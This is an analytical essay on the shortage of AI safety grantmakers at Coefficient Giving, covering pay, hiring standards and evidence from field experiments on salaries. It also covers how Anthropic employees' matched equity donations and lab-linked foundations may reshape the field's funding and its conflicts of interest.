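Coefficient Giving's best-known complaint of a shortage of grantmakers concerns posts outside technical AI safety. In May 2026 it advertised more than ten posts for grantmakers and senior generalists on five other teams, and most of the posts needed no deep technical expertise. Luke Muehlhauser's appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, reported that Coefficient had extended the deadline from 17 to 24 May because too few people had applied, and that it routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer people than planned.

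A month later a pseudonymous commenter posted what they said was Coefficient's rejection email for the same round. According to the email, there were more than 1,500 applications. Coefficient has not confirmed the email in that discussion, but if it is genuine, Coefficient may have had well over a hundred applicants for each post and still too few who met its standard. The email listed what had helped candidates stand out: earlier involvement in AI safety or biosecurity, a good proposal for a new project, and careful reasoning under uncertainty in a short written exercise.

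Some readers doubted that there was a shortage. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on the appeal, estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and that 50 or so make grants. That is 28 workers per grantmaker, or roughly three organisations of ten people, and many of the 1,400 work at labs or in government and need no grants. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than that. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number of people who could work on AI safety with funding matters more than the number who already do. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and argued that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

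Aaron Scher, another commenter, argued more precisely that when a funder has a lot of money and few strong applicants, extra grantmakers are useful only if they can create good projects that nobody has proposed. He had seen little evidence of how often this works, and he expected it to be hard. Coefficient can point to some large new organisations, but most are too young to have shown results.

Grantmakers report a backlog. Julian Hazell, a governance grantmaker, left Coefficient for another funder, the Astralis Foundation, in 2026. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he wrote that he regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals turned down, or left waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. He estimated from old staff lists that Coefficient's programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of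 2025. Coefficient's commitments to AI safety grew about sixfold in the two years to 2026.

By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had coped with its staff shortage partly by shortening its grant investigations and removing steps from its approval process. It committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone. In June, Hazell said that AI safety funders in general were becoming less rigorous than a year earlier. A funder with too few staff may therefore still spend its money on time but know less about where it is going, instead of leaving it unspent as Muehlhauser's appeal warned. Even after these changes, Coefficient described staff time as the main limit on its work.

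### Experienced people or bright beginners

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked Hazell in April 2026 what was stopping funders from hiring, given that plenty of bright young people want to work for charities of this kind. Hazell answered that Coefficient had little trouble attracting them but was short of people with perhaps six or more years of experience who cared about AI safety and could manage others, set strategy and build teams.

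Hazell also thought funders were right to be cautious. A research manager can check a paper before publication, but a busy manager can't easily check a grantmaker's judgement about a founder, and a mistake has worse consequences. This makes funders slow to hire and to let new people work independently. He added that Coefficient had probably made clear mistakes by hiring too slowly.

When Muehlhauser published his appeal in May, Alexander repeated Hazell's answer and concluded that if Coefficient wanted people with six years of experience, its adverts should say so. Otherwise, thousands of capable people would put effort into applications that had no chance. For this reason, he had stopped encouraging suitable friends to respond to such appeals.

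Alexander was also the evaluator who asked why Coefficient left five established organisations (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) short of money. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, most within the past year. The examples therefore suggest that Coefficient may be funding known organisations too little or too slowly, but not that it has overlooked them.

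Muehlhauser disagreed with the claim about experience. He wrote that senior posts and some specialist ones need several years of it, but that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university. He named four people he had hired at that stage, including Hazell himself and Trevor Levin, and said that all four had moved large sums and contributed to strategy within 18 months. Coefficient could take on only so many beginners, though, before it had to find more experienced people to manage them. In September a reader added that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, which, if correct, makes them an unusual sample of new graduates.

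Hazell then clarified that he didn't think grantmakers had to be senior. But he said being bright and young was not enough, because many such applicants lacked other traits the job needs, such as good judgement about people or the ability to spot gaps in the field. The two men's accounts are compatible, since Coefficient can train a limited number of exceptional beginners, and the experienced people who would let it train more are the hardest to find.

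One reader asked why Coefficient didn't offer the job to the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes does, but that many hiring rounds end with too few candidates above its standard, which it keeps high partly because managers' time is scarce. Several people found this hard to reconcile with his warning about idle millions. If one more grantmaker moves $30 million a year, a funder could justify giving a great deal of a manager's time to someone slightly below the standard. Muehlhauser's position makes more sense if a weak grantmaker can do harm, or if new hires will mostly be looking for founders, which takes more judgement than reviewing applications. He expected most of the staff time his team gained to go to strategy and creating new projects.

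### Whether pay explains the shortage

Neither Muehlhauser in his appeal nor Hazell in his answers names pay as a cause. This is only weak evidence that pay is unimportant, since someone appealing for applicants has little reason to dwell on what those applicants would give up. Muehlhauser does mention strong candidates who turn down offers, but he doesn't say how many or why, so nobody outside Coefficient can tell whether they went to labs.

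Coefficient seems to think that pay matters. In September it said it was encouraging organisations it funds to ask for larger budgets, partly so that they could pay higher salaries and compete for the best people. Coefficient recruits from much the same group, so salaries probably affect whom it can hire too.

Pay can hardly be the whole explanation, however. Coefficient reported a severe shortage in its May round, which was for generalists, policy staff and biosecurity specialists. Few of these people would otherwise have become alignment researchers with a lab's equity, so if competition from lab research jobs were the main problem, those posts should have been much easier to fill than technical ones.

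A high standard explains the May round better, because it accounts for both the many applications and the few hires. 80,000 Hours similarly says that funders struggle to hire because they set high standards for anyone they will trust with millions of dollars. But a funder that pays more may still get more applicants who meet the same standard.

The work is also unfamiliar. 80,000 Hours notes that grantmaking has few formal training programmes and that candidates usually build the skills in other jobs. A machine learning researcher knows what a lab job involves and may know dozens of people who have one, but she may never have met an AI safety grantmaker because there are so few. Hazell speculates that experienced people are less willing to try a new kind of work. He also suspects that the people who care most about AI safety tend to love studying a question in depth, which grantmaking rarely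 allows. A higher salary would have to compensate such a person for giving up work she enjoys, so each extra dollar would do less to attract her than the size of the pay gap suggests.

*What's wrong with grantmaking?* gives another explanation, which is that the people who can see what the field lacks have usually thought about it for years, and most already have important jobs they are reluctant to leave. This explanation is the hardest to separate from pay, because many of those jobs are at labs and come with unvested shares. The shortage of managers is also hard to separate from pay. An experienced researcher who could run a team of grantmakers could probably also lead a research group at a lab, where the gap in pay is widest. A funder that sincerely reports a lack of managers might lack them partly because of the salaries it offers.

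Pay is probably a minor cause of the shortage of junior generalists and a larger cause of the shortage of senior technical people, though nobody has measured its effect on either group. Coefficient could do so fairly easily by publishing how many candidates declined its offers in each round, what they did instead and what reason they gave.

### What happens to applicants when pay rises

Economists have tested how pay affects who applies for jobs with a social purpose. The best studies vary the offer at random, so any difference between the groups of applicants comes from the offer.

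In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi worked with the government to advertise a salary of 5,000 pesos a month at randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the others (*Strengthening State Capabilities*, 2013). Applicants took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation for public service. The higher salary attracted applicants who did better on the intelligence test, had earned more in previous jobs and were no less motivated to serve the public.

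The researchers then randomised which of the qualified applicants received an offer. The higher salary raised the share who accepted by about 15 percentage points. The researchers estimated the elasticity of labour supply at around 2, meaning that a 1% increase in pay brought in about 2% more recruits. Higher pay also helped fill posts in the least attractive municipalities.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) studied career prospects instead of pay. Zambia was creating a new post of community health assistant in 48 districts. Recruitment posters stressed the chance of promotion to better jobs in the health service in half of the districts, and service to the community in the rest. The job and its salary were the same everywhere. The career posters attracted applicants who were on average less concerned with helping others, but only among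 the less able applicants. The people hired through the career posters were more able than the other recruits and just as public-spirited. They made 29% more home visits, and child malnutrition in the areas they served fell by 25%.

An experiment in Uganda, reported in *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019), supports the cautious charity. The development organisation BRAC was recruiting health promoters in villages where the job was new. Promoters earned money by selling health products, so their earnings were uncertain, and BRAC could truthfully stress higher figures in some villages and lower ones in others. Where candidates heard the higher figures, more people applied and BRAC was more likely to fill the post. But fewer strongly public-spirited people applied, and those were the people who stayed longest and performed best. Candidates took high earnings as a sign that the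 job did less for the community.

These results weaken the argument that low pay is a good way to select committed staff. In Mexico and Zambia, a more attractive offer brought in more capable people without making recruits less public-spirited. The loss in Uganda arose because candidates knew little about the job and used the pay to guess its purpose. An alignment researcher considering Coefficient knows what the organisation is for, so she would infer little about its motives from a higher salary. Someone from outside the field could be misled by it. Coefficient can question applicants about their motives at length before it hires them, but interviews can't reach people who were discouraged from applying, as happened in Uganda.

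The size of the effect carries over much less well. If the Mexican elasticity held for technical grantmakers, paying a third more would let a team that could hire three people hire five. That raise would take an Associate Program Officer's salary package from $254,000 to about $339,000. A new lab researcher with a $1 million share grant would still get $261,000 a year more, assuming a flat share price. The higher salary in Mexico compared well with what most applicants could earn elsewhere. Because the raise at Coefficient would leave most of the gap with lab pay in place, it may persuade few additional candidates to accept.

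The experiments also measured averages across hundreds or thousands of applicants for nearly identical jobs. Coefficient wants a few people with rare skills, and some of them already know each other and the funder. One person's family circumstances or opinion of Anthropic could decide a whole hiring round. A health ministry can count home visits, but a funder may need years to learn whether a better-paid grantmaker has made better grants.

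The Zambian study may be the most useful of the three to a funder that won't raise pay, because its posters left the job unchanged and affected only which true facts applicants noticed. 80,000 Hours warns that grantmaking experience may not transfer well to work outside AI safety. If funders could show researchers where former grantmakers went next, they might attract some who worry about getting stuck.

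### Where staff go when they leave

The public record contains few moves from funders to labs, and the best documented ones don't involve technical grantmakers. Joe Carlsmith led Open Philanthropy's research on big questions about AI before he left for Anthropic in November 2025. He went to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model, and the written principles it should follow. He moved mainly because he thought the work suited his background and might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also wanted to see firsthand the AI development he had been writing about from a distance. He wasn't sure the decision was right.

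Carlsmith did not give pay as a reason for joining Anthropic. He treated the company's equity as a danger to his judgement, since someone who holds it has less reason to push for measures that would hurt the company. He said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. People seldom announce that they changed jobs for money, and he had shown the post to both employers before publishing, so the absence of pay from his stated reasons is weak evidence that it didn't influence him. But the reasons he gave are specific to the job and would have applied at a much lower salary.

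He also addressed the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. He agreed that this could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company, and that he was adding to the problem.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and had overseen its grantmaking, left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that his work no longer involved much grantmaking. He later joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. His case is too unusual to be evidence about the effect of salaries.

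Jacob Trefethen, who had worked at Coefficient, became head of life sciences at the OpenAI Foundation. He is still a grantmaker, but he doesn't work on AI safety. The Foundation can't offer him shares in OpenAI, so the large gap between lab and funder pay doesn't apply to him.

Several people who made AI safety grants at Coefficient have left for jobs outside the labs. Ajeya Cotra, who led the technical safety programme in 2024, now assesses the risk of losing control of advanced AI at METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do (METR, *Ajeya Cotra*). Matt Putz, who made grants to bring more people into the field, went to the European Commission's AI Office and then to Forethought, a research organisation (Forethought, *Matt Putz*). He is now on METR's technical staff (METR, *Matt Putz*). Hazell moved to another funder.

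Cotra, Putz and Hazell did not leave Coefficient for lab equity, since none of them went to a lab. Cotra's and Putz's moves are consistent with some grantmakers wanting to return to research, though neither profile includes a reason. The pay gap may deter people from becoming grantmakers more than it causes grantmakers to leave. Someone who joined Coefficient from a nonprofit had already decided that lab equity was not worth pursuing, or had never had the chance to get any. There is no public record of researchers who consider grantmaking but stay at their labs, so counting departures would miss most of the effect.

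### Early-career staff and people who can afford the job

When experienced specialists don't take the posts, some of the work goes to people at the start of their careers. Ewart joined the technical team soon after being an undergraduate. Coefficient also takes on fellows through MATS, a training programme it helped to start, as junior grantmakers on the same team. They help to lead investigations, plan new organisations and draft parts of future calls for proposals. MATS says the fellows have about as much freedom as a newly hired grantmaker. A more senior colleague works with them on each grant, so their influence is mostly in choosing which questions to ask and whom to speak to first.

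Inexperience is less of a handicap in a field this young. Someone who has just spent two years on interpretability may understand its open problems better than a manager who left research long ago. But she is less likely to know how organisations fail, or to have the standing to tell a well-known scientist that his plan is weak. Muehlhauser reported favourably on his early hires, but they were generalists working on governance and he was judging his own decisions, so his report is only indirect evidence about technical grants.

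Low pay may also favour people who can afford it, such as those with savings, a well-paid partner or no dependants. This is an inference, because funders don't publish anything about their staff's finances. Hazell, however, was running out of savings when he took the job, and it solved that problem. A grantmaking salary of $150,000 or more is comfortable for most people in their twenties. It is most likely to exclude older researchers with families in expensive cities, who are also the hardest for Coefficient to recruit.

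### Part-time and temporary grantmakers

A part-time post almost removes the pay gap, because the evaluator keeps her main job. Manifund funds small projects through experts who work this way. According to its *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, each expert gets $50,000 to $400,000 to spend on projects they choose. Manifund looks for early projects that need money quickly and that a large funder might miss. A specialist can support work in her own area without persuading a committee, but even the largest of these budgets is far smaller than the $30 million that Muehlhauser expects a new Coefficient grantmaker to move.

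The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on temporary evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, for much larger sums. It planned to give at least $20 million in 2026, according to Manifund. Alexander describes the recommenders as people who have been in the AI safety community for a while but may not have six years of experience in the field. They spend a month or two looking into applications and together direct millions of dollars.

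Each of the fund's recommenders reads applications, discusses them with the others and then estimates how much good an organisation would do with its first dollars and how quickly the benefit would fall as it received more. The recommenders don't have to agree. Software uses their estimates to work out how each of them would spend a budget, giving each small sum in turn to the organisation where that person thinks it would do the most good. The donors decide how much weight each recommender gets and make the final decisions on grants.

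An invented example shows how the fund's process differs from a vote. Two recommenders have $1 million each, and both give a training programme 6 points per dollar. The first gives a mathematics group 10 and a policy group nothing, while the second does the reverse. If the fund averaged their scores, the training programme would win with 6 points against 5 for each of the others. Under the fund's process, the mathematics group and the policy group get $1 million each, because each has one strong supporter. If the first recommender thought the mathematics group's second half-million would be worth only 5 points per dollar, the software would send that half-million to the training programme.

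The process therefore suits unusual technical projects that at least one recommender understands, because a single specialist can get a project funded that everyone else finds obscure. Without such a specialist, the project may have no supporter, so the choice of recommenders largely decides which kinds of research have a chance of being funded.

Alexander thought the fund posed a problem for Coefficient. If people with a month or two to spare can make good grants, Coefficient should be able to hire such people easily. If those people can't make good grants, the fund is doing harm, and he would want to know so that he could stop supporting it. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient was already happy to support many of the fund's grantees. For some others, he had private information that made him more pessimistic, and he wondered whether recommenders with more time and context would have made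 the same choices. A reader suggested that Coefficient share what it knows with the fund. That would be an easy improvement, though grantees who told Coefficient things in confidence might object.

The two kinds of funder also do different work. As far as Muehlhauser knows, almost all of the fund's grants go to organisations that apply. Someone hired for two months can compare a hundred applications, but she can't spend half a year persuading a scientist to leave a university and start an institute, then help him find staff. Part-time evaluators can handle some applications and renewals for full-time grantmakers. But if no organisation is pursuing a line of technical research and nobody has applied to, a funder still needs someone who knows the subject well and is willing to do the job full-time.

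## Lab employees as donors

High lab pay also creates new funders. An alignment researcher who stays at Anthropic and gives away some of her shares can decide where safety money goes without becoming a grantmaker. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its scheme to match gifts of equity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Their pledges and the company's match may be worth about $76 billion in total, roughly forty times what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Only an unknown share of this money will go to AI safety.

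### How the donation match works

An employee first pledges to give some of her shares to charity. No money moves at this stage. She can donate only vested shares, so a recent hire with RSUs has to wait until some of them vest.

When an employee donates shares, Anthropic adds shares of its own. It gives one share for each share donated by anyone with an offer letter dated 17 May 2024 or later, according to the matching plan that Protos quotes. It gives three for each share donated by longer-serving staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

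Anthropic makes its match in Class N shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says these carry the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, except that they have no vote. They generally convert to Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity should be able to get the market price. The match can take a couple of months to arrive. For shares that staff donated in August 2026, Anthropic delivered it in October.

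The employee can give to a charity directly or use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which she recommends grants later. Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. She can claim the tax deduction when the shares enter the account, before she has chosen any charity. That suits someone who has had one very profitable year and has no time to study what to fund, but it also lets the money sit in the account for years.

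Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that shareholders bear the cost of the match. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares, about 3% of the company, for the match. In return, it gets a recruiting advantage that funders would struggle to copy. If a new hire with a $1 million share grant plans to give half of it away, the match adds another $500,000 for the causes she cares about.

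Pledging also gives employees some power inside the company. Anthropic issues employees other than the founders a class of shares that have no economic value but carry votes on a limited set of matters. According to the newsletter thezvi's reading of the prospectus, each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

### What the estimates cover

The $76 billion figure comes from TechCrunch, which estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. Both estimates are based on a price of about $95 a share and cover pledges made before 30 September 2026.

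A few hundred people probably control nearly four-fifths of the $76 billion in pledges and matching funds. The company would add $23 billion if it matched every gift one to one, and $69 billion if it matched every gift three to one. A match of $53 billion implies that about 65% of the pledged shares belong to staff who qualify for three to one. With the match, those staff direct about $60 billion. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, and some of them joined after the terms changed in May, so probably only a few hundred qualify.

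The employees' pledges are one of four pools of Anthropic shares intended for public purposes. The table values each at the $83 offer price.

| Pool | Shares | Value at $83 | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges (80% of their equity) | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | The seven founders |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About 850 million | $71 billion | Anthropic, under rules it has yet to publish |
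| Company match | More than 550 million | $46 billion | The employees who donate |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | The employees who donate |

Together these four pools come to about 18% of the company, close to Anthropic's own figure of "roughly 20 percent". Their total value, about $250 billion, depends on the price of a single stock, so if that price halves, all four pools halve. Each $10 change in the share price changes the combined value of the employees' pledges and the match by about $8 billion.

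Employees may also fail to carry out their pledges, though the August gifts are the best evidence so far that many will give what they pledged. Anthropic's match of about $2 billion means that staff gave between $670 million and $2 billion of their own money, depending on how many qualified for the three-to-one match. But the match delivered in October was about a twentieth of what Anthropic has reserved.

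Because of the lock-up, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, how quickly they give is up to them. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, told the Associated Press that he expects this younger generation to give quickly. He has an interest in that being true, since his company manages their accounts. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks the sense of danger around AI should make these donors feel more urgency than earlier ones, but he notes that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

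### How much could reach AI safety

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that most of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good. Effective altruists also fund work against extreme poverty and animal suffering, and charities in those fields are also preparing for donations. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes philanthropies for such neglected causes already talking to potential donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of mobile phones so that it can pay more people.

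A table of scenarios is more useful than a single forecast. In each scenario, the share price stays steady, a fraction of the $76 billion goes to AI safety, and that money is spread over five, ten or twenty years.

| Share going to AI safety | Over 20 years | Over 10 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $380 million a year | $760 million a year | $1.5 billion a year |
| 30% | $1.1 billion a year | $2.3 billion a year | $4.6 billion a year |
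| 50% | $1.9 billion a year | $3.8 billion a year | $7.6 billion a year |

If lab employees donated even a tenth of their money over ten years, they would add about 40% to the $1.85 billion that the field expects to give in 2026. If they donated a larger share quickly, they would become a bigger source of AI safety funding than Coefficient, even without any of the founders' $112 billion.

### A donor and a grantmaker compared

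An early employee who makes a one-time gift of $10 million with a three-to-one match directs $40 million, and a new hire who gives $500,000 with a one-to-one match directs $1 million. A grantmaker who moves $30 million of other people's money a year directs $120 million over the four years it takes the new hire's shares to vest.

The donors have more freedom. Either of them can support a project after one conversation, without writing up the case for it, and can back something that Coefficient has turned down. No colleague has to approve their decisions, so they can also favour a friend's organisation or follow a fashion. Their main restriction is that the company matches only gifts to charity. A donor who wants to support a political campaign would presumably have to use her own after-tax money, without a match. The grantmaker needs someone's approval, has to meet her funder's standard and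 may have to leave out areas that its donors dislike, but she can spend all her working time on grant decisions.

The amounts each person adds are harder to compare because they depend on the counterfactual. If the early employee had kept her $10 million, charities would also have lost the match, so the whole $40 million is additional. But if she had never taken the job, someone else would have held similar shares and might have given some away. If there was an even chance that this person would have given as much to the same causes, the early employee's expected contribution is $20 million. For the new hire, the same reasoning gives $500,000 to $1 million.

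The grantmaker's money would mostly have gone to charity anyway, so she adds only the improvement she makes to it.

| Person | Money directed over four years | Contribution against the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Early employee, three-to-one match | $40 million | $20 million to $40 million |
| New hire, one-to-one match | $1 million | $500,000 to $1 million |
| Grantmaker, 1% improvement | $120 million | $1.2 million |
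| Grantmaker, 10% improvement | $120 million | $12 million |

These figures assume the donors choose as well as an average AI safety funder. Someone who picks charities in her spare time may do worse, while a specialist who knows one technical area well may do better.

The early employee contributes far more by donating than they would by grantmaking. A grantmaker would have to improve her grants by 33% to contribute $40 million in four years. But the early employee joined Anthropic in 2023, which is no longer an option for someone choosing a job today. A grantmaker who improves her grants by only 1% adds more than a new hire's donation.

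The new hire also does research. In the earlier comparison, she could equal the value of that research as a grantmaker by improving $30 million a year in grants by 1.3%. Donating $500,000 over four years, with the match, adds as much as $250,000 a year to the value of the lab job, which raises the threshold to about 2.2%. That is still a modest improvement for a good grantmaker, so the option to donate strengthens the case for the lab job but doesn't settle it.

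Even after giving away half her shares, she keeps $475,000 a year before tax if the share price stays flat, which is $221,000 more than an Associate Program Officer earns. A candidate who cares about both her own income and AI safety may reasonably find it hard to turn down a job that lets her earn more and donate, which probably makes it harder for funders to recruit able people who are also generous.

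Over time, though, lab employees' wealth could help funders hire them. Someone with several million dollars in vested shares can live comfortably on a grantmaker's salary, and may prefer choosing which projects to fund to running experiments. She would have to disclose or sell her remaining shares to avoid a conflict of interest.

### Who advises the donors

Few lab employees have time to investigate charities properly. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which connects funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A busy donor can give to organisations she already knows or put money into a pooled fund. She can also hire or consult an adviser. Otherwise she will probably leave the money in a donor-advised fund until she has time to think about it.

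Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his relationships with philanthropic advisers may be more important. He expects new donors to face requests from anyone who can find their email address, so he has tried to approach them gently. If many charities reason as he does, advisers will have a good deal of influence over which proposals donors see and where their money goes.

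In AI safety, Longview and Coefficient are the obvious sources of advice, since both already advise major donors. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot in response to the new money. He added that there was plenty of room for other organisations, saying, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role".

More donors therefore mean more work for the same small group of grantmakers. If each grantmaker handles $30 million a year, donations of $760 million a year would occupy about 25 of them, and $4.6 billion would occupy about 150. Hazell estimated that there are 30 to 60 worldwide. Some gifts need hardly any investigation, since a donor can send $1 million to a well-known research nonprofit without help. But established organisations can use only a limited amount of extra money. The five that Scott Alexander listed would together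 use another $50 million, a small part of even the $760 million.

New donors could also raise grantmakers' pay. One per cent of $760 million a year would give each of those 25 people an extra $300,000, closing most of the $346,000 gap between their pay and that of a new hire at Anthropic. Donors who have worked at a lab know what good technical judgement costs there, and some may pay for it by hiring their own advisers. Existing funders would then have to raise pay or lose staff. Unless more people become able to do the work, higher pay would mostly move grantmakers from one funder to another.

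Funders also have reason to be careful about expanding before the money arrives. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's main backers until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and organisations that had planned around his money had to find other donors or shrink. Shorb says effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Donations from thousands of Anthropic employees could still fall all at once, because their wealth comes from the same company.

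### Foundations tied to a lab

Anthropic is also creating a large funder of its own. In October 2026 it announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. UA.News reports that the fund has since received nearly 850 million shares.

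For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares to the fund. UA.News puts the first threshold at $124.50 a share, one and a half times the offer price. The shares traded slightly above that on 4 December, so the board may soon make its first decision on whether to add shares. Another 2% would be worth about $42 billion at the threshold price, more than twenty times the field's expected giving for 2026.

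Very little of this may go to AI safety. Anthropic has suggested large gifts to established nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and work on AI's effects on jobs. It has committed $200 million to studying those effects, and UA.News describes this as the fund's first commitment. The purposes are broad enough to include safety research, but the announcement did not single it out. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political contributions in any country.

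Anthropic has not yet explained who will choose the recipients. Because the fund is a subsidiary, Anthropic's management or board could presumably control every grant unless the company sets up a more independent arrangement. Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months, along with a public-benefit report on progress towards its mission. Unlike a private foundation, a company's subsidiary does not have to list its grants in a public tax return, so outsiders will depend on what Anthropic decides to publish.

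The OpenAI Foundation is larger and older. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion at the company's early 2026 valuation of roughly $850 billion. Its expected AI safety giving for the year, $250 million, is about 0.1 per cent of the stake's value. As a charity, it must list most of its larger American grants in its annual return, but these returns come out long after its board has decided on the grants.

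Both organisations have a conflict of interest if they fund AI safety. A program officer at the OpenAI Foundation might receive a strong proposal to test whether OpenAI's safeguards work. A bad result could lower the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, which pays for all its other work, including its research on diseases. The board could still approve the project, and a safer OpenAI may well be worth more in the long run. But a researcher who wants to publish embarrassing findings would be sensible to seek some of her funding elsewhere.

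### Whether lab money will avoid the labs' critics

Critics of the labs worry that employees' donations will have the same problem in a milder form. A donor with $50 million in Anthropic shares who gives away $10 million still has $40 million whose value depends on the company's success. She may hesitate to fund a campaign for strict regulation or a halt to frontier development, and if she did fund one, she would have to face colleagues who think it is misguided.

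The bias could arise without any self-interest. People who join a lab's safety team usually believe that technical research can make advanced AI safe, and that working with the most capable models helps, so they will tend to fund more technical research. If the critics are right that the problem can't be solved in time, or that only political limits on AI would help, honest donors could spend most of the new money on the wrong work.

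Nonprofits may also adjust their work to please potential donors. One that hopes for gifts from Anthropic staff has a reason to soften a report on Anthropic, even if no donor asks it to. This is hard for outsiders to detect because they don't see what was cut before publication.

The usual reply is that the donors are numerous, know the subject and can give to any charity they like. Roughly 2,650 employees take part in the match, and an unpopular project needs only a few supporters among them. If each had just one chance in a thousand of backing a particular critic of the labs, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is

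1 − 0.999^2,650 ≈ 93%

But these donors don't decide independently, because they share an employer and often friends and advisers. The money is also much more concentrated than the number of donors suggests. A few hundred early employees probably direct most of the staff money, and the seven founders have pledged more than all the other staff and the match combined. A critic might well raise $50,000 from one sympathetic engineer but still be unable to pay five salaries.

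Lab employees' knowledge helps them more in judging technical work than in judging a lobbying strategy or a public campaign. A lab researcher may know which safety tests a company could pass without being safe, and she can fund better ones. She could also be a more demanding judge of evaluation research than an outside grantmaker who has never seen an unreleased model.

Other funders can correct some of the imbalance. If lab employees pay for most technical research, Coefficient could move money into areas they neglect. This works only if Coefficient is willing to fund those areas and knows what the employees are supporting, which can be difficult to find out when they give through donor-advised funds.

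Coefficient is also linked to Anthropic, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, its charitable budget rises and falls with Anthropic's valuation. As lab wealth becomes a larger part of the field's money, critics of the labs who want funding with no such connection will have fewer funders to approach.
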